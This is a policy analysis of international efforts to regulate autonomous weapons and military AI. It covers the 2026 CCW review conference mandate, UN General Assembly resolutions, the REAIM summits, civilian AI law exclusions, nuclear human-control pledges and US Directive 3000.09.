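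The ban on blinding laser weapons required the major powers to give up little. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damage a soldier's eyes, and few armed forces had plans that depended on blinding people. The United States dropped its opposition only weeks before the conference.

Autonomy is much harder to isolate than a single type of weapon. An army can give up one kind of laser without changing how it fights, but a limit on standing authority would affect air defence, drone fleets and the command networks that connect them. So although the laser protocol is good evidence that the CCW can ban a narrow class of weapon, it is only weak evidence that the CCW can restrict how forces are commanded.

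The protocol took effect 33 months after its adoption. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect around mid-2031.

### What governments wanted in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. Delegations had three main proposals for the expert group's next mandate.

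| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Ambassador Schialer of Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

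Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, circulated his draft on 23 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The draft was a chair's attempt at a compromise, but his country, Peru, had already called for negotiations. In 2025 Peru joined Austria, France, Germany and others in a working paper on the subject (United Nations, 2025). The states behind that initiative considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 states agreed (Automated Decision Research, 2026, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*).

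Austria wanted a binding protocol and told the September meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding issues. France was more flexible, saying that the next mandate could be one to negotiate but offering to work towards whatever could win consensus. According to Politico reporting cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), France called in November for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

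In its public statement in September, Britain asked for a mandate with broad support and avoided saying whether the rules should be legally binding. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, the United States, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye resisted binding rules.

China said it supported the continuous development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. That wording would let China accept either a protocol or a much weaker document.

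Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States was willing to draft a document, but preferred a non-binding one and a five-year mandate. In September it had also proposed subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges in which states would explain how they apply IHL to these weapons. Such exchanges could be useful even without a treaty, because little is known about the orders under which armed forces use their systems.

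### The dispute over observers

In November, Russia first objected to how observers speak at CCW meetings, an issue unrelated to autonomous weapons. The European Union has attended these meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the whole segment to stop if any party complained of a breach.

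Ireland said this would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The United States and Britain also criticised the conditions. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas.

On the opening day, Russia also blocked the conference's agenda. Delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working. They moved the talks on autonomous weapons into informal, closed sessions without the EU and other observers. This let the negotiations continue but left no public transcript of who proposed or refused each phrase.

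### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most governments at the conference supported a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count of 98 halfway through the week, and *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, puts the number at around 100.

The most detailed account of the last two days is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, a commentator who favours a treaty. According to Løvold, by Thursday evening delegations had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around all the operative parts of the proposal to negotiate a protocol. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters then accepted an instrument with both binding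 and non-binding elements.

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia reportedly objected to. By half past three, those words were gone, and the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Russia's head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

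Russia largely got what it wanted and the United States got less, though Løvold concludes that both got what they wanted. The United States had asked for five years and an expressly non-binding document, but the conference gave the group two years and left a binding protocol possible.

### The new mandate

The expert group's previous mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", in the words of a United Nations (2025) document. It must now use those elements, which the conference formally endorsed, to write the instrument itself. 日本時事新聞 describes the main terms of the new mandate from the conference's final document:

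- The instrument should specify the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS, and how states can carry them out.
- The group must consider whether IHL needs codifying and developing.
- Its report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The group will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The chair will brief the CCW's parties when they meet on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will report to their meeting in 2028.

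Because the group adopts its report by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for a protocol. The United States or Russia could accept every paragraph of the instrument and still insist that it remain voluntary.

The mandate to consider developing the law at least lets states return to the gaps in the September text. Norway could again propose requiring a system to get new authorisation after a certain number of attacks. The ICRC could again press for the bans it has proposed on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably.

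The group may also need to clarify which fixed target lists its definition covers. 日本時事新聞 summarises the named-target exception as applying when people decide both the specific target and when to attack it. If states read it that way, a commander could not exempt a fleet by listing 300 sites and letting software choose when to strike them over 30 days.

### What the General Assembly has asked for

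The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so Russia cannot veto its resolutions. The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the wording has moved gradually towards negotiations. The votes for 2023 to 2025 are from the full Assembly. The 2026 vote took place on 29 October in the First Committee, where all members debate disarmament before the Assembly votes.

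| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The Secretary-General should collect states' views and report on them | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | States should hold informal consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | CCW parties should complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 | CCW parties should move to negotiating an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

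Austria and 20 other states sponsored the draft of the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The adopted text calls on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements", which they did the following September.

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but against those of 2025 and 2026. In the October 2026 vote, the resolution had the support of 163 governments. Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea joined the United States in voting no, and China abstained. All the opponents except North Korea are parties to the CCW, so any of those four could block the same measures in Geneva.

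A resolution of this kind does not bind even the states that vote for it, so voting yes does not legally prevent a government from signing a 30-day order for 200 drones. The UN Charter lets the Assembly make recommendations on disarmament, but the Assembly can impose legal duties only in a few areas, such as the UN budget. Resolutions can help show that states regard a rule as customary law, as the International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. These resolutions are poor evidence of that because they call for talks about rules without stating a rule that limits what a commander may delegate.

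### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue that IHL already covers autonomous weapons and that states need to apply it better rather than add to it. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces used them properly. It also argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and follow it without waiting for ratification.

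The argument from flexibility has some merit. A treaty written around today's drones could soon be out of date, and states can find it very hard to amend a treaty by consensus. The argument from speed is weaker. The United States proposed to finish a first version by the end of 2029, a year after the deadline for a draft protocol in Schialer's plan. Ratifying the protocol would take more time, but governments can follow it voluntarily before it takes effect.

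Supporters of a treaty reply that states read the existing law too differently. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. The disagreement between the ICRC and Sari over the standing-order case supports this argument, because it suggests that two governments could apply the same article in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same order.

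That disagreement shows a need for clearer rules, but not necessarily for binding ones. A detailed voluntary text could specify for legal advisers how long an assessment stays valid and when staff must check the area again. The case for a treaty is strongest where clarifying existing law would not be enough. IHL, as most states read it, does not cap the number of attacks under one order or require a person to approve each one. If governments want such limits to survive a change of president or the start of a war, they need new law.

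The US argument also puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The armed forces that would be restricted hold most of the evidence needed to meet that burden, such as approval records and investigations of mistaken strikes.

### A treaty outside the CCW

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one without Russia. When CCW states agreed to only modest limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they adopted a ban on anti-personnel mines the next year. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which produced a treaty in 2008. Before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" for autonomous weapons on the same model.

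States could also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Other states took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week. China abstained, then joined the treaty in 2020.

Treaties made this way can influence states outside them. The trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared after the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and the United States, which never joined it, largely stopped laying them for many years. A working paper for the next review of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) credits that convention with strengthening the global norm against the weapons.

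But the influence is limited, especially in wartime. An earlier paper for the same review (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026) reports new casualties and increased use, transfer and production of cluster munitions by states outside the treaty. Lithuania left that treaty in 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have also left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

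Governments that refused to join a treaty would find a rule on standing authority easier to evade than a ban on mines. A mine injures people years after a war, and investigators can photograph it and often identify its manufacturer. The wreckage of a drone does not show who or what chose its target, so the public would have less evidence with which to press those governments.

A separate treaty could still include the limits that the CCW's parties rejected, such as requiring fresh approval after a set number of attacks. Its members could refuse to buy or export command software that lacks this approval step, which might persuade companies to build it in for every customer. Officers from member states serving in a joint headquarters would need to know whether they could help draft an American standing order. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members fight alongside states that use the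 banned weapons, within limits, and US military allies would probably demand the same allowance.

Some supporters of negotiations oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks elsewhere could deepen divisions. Japan has argued for rules that the states with advanced technology also accept. Its concern is understandable because Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without them would restrict Japan but not these three heavily armed neighbours.

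In the standing-order case, the main weakness of a separate treaty is that it would not bind states that stay out. Of the states most likely to issue such an order, the United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly not join, at least at first. China's record on the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that it might join later if the limits suited it. A treaty among the other hundred or so governments could stop delegation on this scale from becoming normal in most of the world's armed forces, but not in those closest to practising it.

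## Which international commitments address military AI outside weapons?

The Geneva talks cover only weapons, so they leave out software that directs troop movements, ranks intelligence or drafts plans. The UN General Assembly and a series of summits have addressed military AI as a whole. Their texts are broad enough to cover command software, whether or not it counts as a weapon, but none of them names a conventional military decision that a human must make. The only military decision that states have said a human must make is whether to use nuclear weapons.

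### Resolutions on military AI

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), resolution 79/239, was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. It is separate from the yearly resolutions on autonomous weapons. It covers systems from the earliest design work to retirement, and includes "systems that support military operations" as well as weapons.

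The Assembly asks little of states in the resolution. In the numbered paragraphs, it affirms that international law applies to military AI and encourages governments to assess the technology's effects, hold exchanges and help developing countries. It refers to human control only in the preamble, where it mentions the need for safeguards, including "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". These safeguards are meant to keep the use of AI responsible and in line with each state's existing obligations. The resolution does not mention decision support, command and control, or delegation.

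In the First Committee, 165 states voted for the draft. North Korea and Russia voted against it, and six states abstained, including Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to the United Nations.

The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The resulting report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), summarises states' submissions on opportunities and challenges and lists existing and proposed norms. No government has to accept anything in it.

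The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, on 1 December 2025. The United Nations reported 167 votes in favour and five against. In the resolution, the Assembly decided to hold a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, after which UNODA would send the First Committee a written factual summary.

The United States had supported the 2024 resolution but opposed this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That charge is out of proportion to three days of discussion, but the worry about where such discussions lead has some basis, since the resolutions on autonomous weapons went from collecting views to calling for negotiations in three years.

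The Geneva meeting took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that experts there described decision-support software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and the Maven system that US forces used to help find targets in Iran. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and make unintended escalation more likely.

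Participants considered a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. The ban would cover the target-list case, which the Geneva definition leaves out. The pledge might cover it too, depending on whether proposing a target counts as part of the decision. They did not agree on any measure, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. They mostly agreed more consultations would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states work out possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

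In October the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. Its director, Robin Geiss, had warned that AI was on course to crowd out human decisions in war (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), Geiss was vague about what the forum would do but argued that companies' design choices help determine whether military AI is predictable and can operate lawfully. UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for industry. These could recommend building command software so that an administrator cannot quietly switch off the approval step, though a military customer could still order a version without it.

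### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). Each summit has produced a non-binding document, and the number of governments endorsing these documents has fallen from one summit to the next.

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
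| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | About 60 | 61 at the summit | 35 of 85 attending |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Unusually, both the United States and China support the Call to Action. Its endorsers accepted that AI can influence decisions and agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for them. They also called for human oversight that takes into account people's limited time and capacity. That qualification could support either reading of the standing-order case. A cautious government might conclude that nobody should try to oversee 200 drones at once because nobody can, while a bolder one might conclude that software should do what people are too slow to do. Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the document, and the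 hosts did not invite Russia.

The Seoul Blueprint covers more than weapons, and lists decision support in combat among the applications that deserve attention. Under its principles, humans remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Endorsing states should also maintain "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.

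The principle on responsibility does not limit delegation, because the commander who signs the 30-day order may accept full responsibility for every strike while the software decides which strikes to make.

At A Coruña, Spain, 35 governments, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, according to Dawn. They also supported risk assessments, testing, training, and sharing information about national oversight where security permits. Sharing this information could help other states learn how an armed force authorises its command software, though the security exception would let a government withhold the authorising order itself.

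The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the situation at A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible rules but fear restricting themselves while rivals do not. This probably explains some of the fall in support, but it cannot explain all of it, because the document would have restricted governments only weakly. The change of administration in Washington is a more likely reason for the American refusal, given how the United States had voted in New York two months earlier.

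### The military exclusions in civilian AI law

Binding law on AI does exist, but its drafters left armed forces out.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, with duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. But Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. It also exempts systems from outside the EU market if their output is used in the Union only for those purposes.

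The EU AI Act exempts military AI only if it is used exclusively for excluded purposes. If a company sells the same scheduling program to a haulage firm and an army, the Act applies to the program. It also applies to a military system that the police later adopt. Command software that assigns targets to armed drones has no civilian use, so an EU government could put it into service without meeting any of the Act's requirements on human oversight. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly by describing public international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI. Most states, however, interpret that law as not requiring a person to approve each strike.

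The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) is even broader than the EU exclusion: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Under a separate paragraph, parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The defence exclusion has no such condition.

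The UN also separates its work on civilian AI from military AI. In November 2026 an Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) notes that the draft excluded military uses. The mandates of the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance also cover only the non-military domain. A government can therefore support strict oversight of AI in hospitals or banks without taking a position on its army's use of AI.

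### The decision that states have reserved for humans

Nuclear weapons are the exception. In the working paper mentioned earlier, Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use them. Britain separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. The US Congress later made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

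China did not join the 2022 paper. But on 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the two countries had taken this position together. The understanding was one sentence in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, with no definitions or means of verification.

The Seoul Blueprint already contained the longer wording from 2022, which the United States had cut from the Political Declaration. To address the concern that this clause could legitimise nuclear weapons, the Blueprint added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world without them.

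On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly called for "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, until states eliminate the weapons. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for the resolution, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Three of those six had publicly endorsed the resolution's central idea.

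The formulas are not identical, and the differences help to explain the votes.

| Commitment | What humans must control | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons | Britain, France, United States |
| Lima understanding, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | China, United States |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Same as the 2022 paper | 61 states at the summit |
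| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems for nuclear weapons | 118 states |

Klare treats the American vote as part of the same resistance to international oversight that led Washington to oppose resolution 80/58. For Britain and France, scope is a more plausible objection than general hostility to UN discussions of military AI, since both supported the 2024 predecessor of resolution 80/58. A commitment about whole systems invites questions about each part, including the radio links and sensor networks that a commitment about decisions would leave a government free to automate. Nuclear-armed states also dislike discussing their most secret equipment in a forum where states without nuclear weapons hold a large majority. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) lists this divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, along with great-power rivalry, among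 the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

Some supporters of disarmament found the resolution too weak. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* pointed out that the text does not necessarily stop states from putting AI into nuclear command systems. It still urged all governments to vote for the resolution and develop the common understandings and confidence-building measures it requests.

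### Why the nuclear limit was possible

A decision to use nuclear weapons is rare and easy to recognise. In the United States only the president can order it, and in France the authority also rests with the president. Diplomats could therefore reserve this decision for humans without sorting through thousands of daily choices. Armed forces make conventional targeting decisions at every level down to a single soldier, and much of the argument in Geneva was about where one decision ends and the next begins.

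The promise also required little change from the states that made it. Nuclear-armed governments already wanted humans to make any launch decision, because an unauthorised launch could destroy their own country. They had built locks, codes and procedures to prevent one long before anyone proposed a norm on AI. The nuclear commitments therefore show that states can agree on a decision-based limit, but they are weak evidence that states would accept one that forced them to change how they fight.

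Time is short in both cases, so speed does not cleanly separate them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have only a few minutes of that to decide. Governments still keep a person in the process because protection against a false alarm is worth the delay. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was wrong. A ship under missile attack, however, may have only a few seconds, and a rule requiring human approval could leave the crew unable to defend themselves.

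Nuclear history also shows that the phrase "human control" can mislead. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, for example if an attack made it impossible to reach the president. This was almost exactly the same kind of standing authority as the 30-day order, except that it was delegated to people. Humans still controlled the decision, but the president, who held the political authority, made part of it before knowing the facts.

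If a president instead gave such authority to software, the sentence from Lima would leave room to argue that a human still controlled the decision because the president had made it in advance. The 2022 formula is much harder to get around because it covers making the decision, carrying it out, and the information on which it rests. It would keep people involved at each critical step between the warning and the launch.

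### Could states copy it for conventional force?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with humans alone and that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The second demand would extend the nuclear principle to any attack that could kill someone.

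Meeting it would not require a prohibitive number of staff. Under the standing order, 200 drones that each attack once a day need 200 approvals a day. At six minutes each, the rate in the target-list case, that is 20 hours of work, or two officers on ten-hour shifts. Strikes would not be evenly spaced, and some decisions need far longer than six minutes, so a real headquarters might want ten officers or more, which a force that can afford 200 reusable armed drones can probably also afford.

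A rule requiring human approval for every strike would meet much stronger resistance than the nuclear commitments did, mainly because jamming can cut off a drone that is waiting for approval and urgent defence may leave no time for it. A country might also gain a real advantage over its rivals by letting software direct conventional drones, whereas no country gains from software launching nuclear weapons by mistake.

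States could instead look for conventional decisions that, like the nuclear one, are few, made at a high level, and dangerous to everyone if a machine gets them wrong. Three such decisions seem suitable.

- Opening fire on another state's forces when no armed conflict is under way, apart from immediate self-defence.
- Attacking another country's nuclear forces or the radars that warn it of a nuclear attack.
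- Extending a campaign to a new country or a new class of targets.

A rule on these decisions would restrict armed forces much less than requiring approval for every strike, because the decisions rarely need to be made within seconds and most governments would already expect a senior person to make them. The rule would also cover software that gives orders to human crews, which is not a weapon in the Geneva sense. As with any limit on delegation, a government could still hide a breach, but the start of a war or a strike on an early-warning radar is a public event that other states would investigate.

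The weak point of the first of the three is that a government could describe almost any border incident as self-defence. The exception would then cover software with standing authority to return fire. Drafters could narrow the exception by allowing the software to stop an incoming missile but not to attack the launcher, base or headquarters behind it.

### The strongest clauses and the standing order

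The Seoul Blueprint's call for appropriate human involvement is probably the strongest of the clauses that already apply to conventional force. The United States endorsed the Blueprint, and the clause applies to command software whether or not that software counts as a weapon. But a commander could comply by signing the order, setting its limits and having staff watch the fleet. The Blueprint does not define what would be inappropriate, and it has no body to settle disagreements.

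The 2022 nuclear formula is stronger, but it does not cover this order because the 200 drones carry conventional explosives. If states adopted the same wording for conventional attacks, a person would have to maintain control and involvement in every action critical to informing or executing a decision to attack. Choosing a radar, deciding when to strike it and sending the drone are all critical to execution. The software does all three for 30 days without human involvement, so the order would break the rule. The commander's signature would not be enough, because it authorises those actions without involving anyone in them.

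The word "informing" would affect the target-list case too. An officer who approves a proposal takes part only in executing the decision, so a state that seriously applied the formula would also need analysts who could examine the sources behind each proposal.

Even without such a rule, the order could create a nuclear danger. One of its five target classes is air-defence radars, some of which also help warn of a nuclear attack. If the software struck one of these belonging to a nuclear-armed state, that government might think a larger attack had begun. None of the nuclear commitments forbids such a strike, because they cover only a state's control of its own nuclear weapons. The commander could remove most of the risk by listing those radars in the order as targets that only a person may approve.

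## Do national policies carry out the norms, and can other states check?

A non-binding norm affects a commander only if the commander's government turns it into an order. The United States is the best-documented example, because it publishes its policy on autonomous weapons and the Political Declaration took much of its content from American policy. Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before they enter service. The directive does little to limit how much authority a commander may then give those weapons, and other states cannot see whether the Pentagon follows the directive.

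### What the directive regulates

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such a system counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

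A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The directive expressly excludes a general class of target, and even a single model of tank. In September 2026, Ambassador In den Bosch gave the Geneva definition almost the same meaning, but only in a statement read into the record, whereas the American rule is in the directive's text.

Under the directive, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and decide when to fire. A weapon therefore remains semi-autonomous if its software only chooses when to strike the sites on a commander's fixed list, a gap the directive shares with the Geneva definition.

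The directive's best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level of judgement and no point at which anyone must exercise it, so a commander could exercise it when signing an order. A Pentagon official described the policy as stricter in June 2026, telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not use that phrase, and it defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without a further decision by an operator.

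The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, said so at the time, according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare reports that many people, including people inside the Pentagon, wrongly believe that it bans some weapons.

The clause closest to a limit on standing authority requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Software under the 30-day order would therefore have to stop or ask on day 31. But a 300-day order would also satisfy the clause, because the limit depends on what the commander intends.

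### Who reviews a weapon, and who can skip the review

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that tests were realistic, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

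Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and fire only at objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

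The second and third exemptions cover many cases where waiting for a human could lead to deaths, such as a missile attack on a ship, but neither would cover 200 drones hunting artillery across 2,400 square kilometres.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Congress added a section on notification of waivers to the defence act for 2026, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Legislators may therefore learn of a waiver, but foreign governments have no right to be told.

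It is hard to judge how demanding the review is in practice. In 2019, seven years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. At a January 2023 briefing attended by Human Rights Watch (2023) and other groups, an official would not discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon gave DefenseScoop (2023) the same answer that September. The silence could mean that the reviewers were strict and nobody sought approval, that few weapons met the criteria, or that officials granted waivers.

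### Does command software need a review?

The US directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. A program that only proposes targets, routes supply convoys or flies surveillance drones therefore needs no senior approval under the directive, however much authority the program has. American policy is narrower here than the Political Declaration, which asks for senior oversight of military AI with high-consequence applications.

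Software that sends armed drones to targets is harder to classify. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the US military's dictionary, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. In the standing-order case, that should include the server. The whole system then counts as autonomous because the commander has specified only five classes of target. On that reading, it needs both senior reviews.

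A procurement office could reach a different answer in good faith. One team buys the drones as semi-autonomous weapons, since each drone attacks only the target it receives. Another team buys the server's program as a command system. Neither product needs a senior review, and nobody submits the combined system for one because the teams bought its parts separately.

To guard against this, the directive requires combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run US operations, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon beyond the exemptions without senior approval. The rule would also apply to an officer who switched off the approval step in the target-list case, if the software was connected to weapons. But it depends on commanders recognising that a network connection or a changed setting has created an autonomous weapon.

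| | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone case | Autonomous weapon | Required twice |
| Target-list case | Not a weapon, or semi-autonomous if connected to weapons | Not required, unless designers included an autonomous mode |
| Standing-order case | Autonomous weapon, if the server and drones are one system | Required twice |

*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still apply the definition to the drone or munition and miss the software that commands it. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets, whether it runs inside a munition or on a server. It also urges the armed forces to begin experimenting with autonomy now, so its aim is not to slow the Pentagon down. Work from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, also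 finds the directive's scope insufficient for recent military AI.

Even under a wider definition, officials would approve a system and its intended uses without reviewing the order itself. A modified version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The list does not include duration or the number of weapons. If officials had approved the command software after seeing plans to use 20 drones for three days, a commander could argue that using 200 drones for 30 days was the same mission on a larger scale, unless the approval set a limit.

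In one respect the directive is firmer than the Geneva text. It requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technologies and data sources used, and its principles for AI include traceability and reliability. Similar terms were removed from the Geneva text in its final days, partly at American insistence. The United States evidently considers such requirements practical for its own forces but does not want them in an international text.

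### The rewrite that Trump ordered

American policy changed direction in 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in a memorandum on AI adoption. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that.

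The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its text. There seems to be no public report of a new directive, but that doesn't prove the Pentagon missed the deadline. The 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

The memorandum could lead to a broader directive or a weaker one. It calls for an update to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The term "AI systems" could cover command software that is not a weapon. The memorandum also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct their behavior. But it criticizes bureaucracy and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which officials could cite to justify fewer senior reviews.

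Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the update would prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous weapons. His question also covered attacks based on recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive leaves out when they are not part of a weapon (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought it could be useful for Congress to put the central role of human decisions into law.

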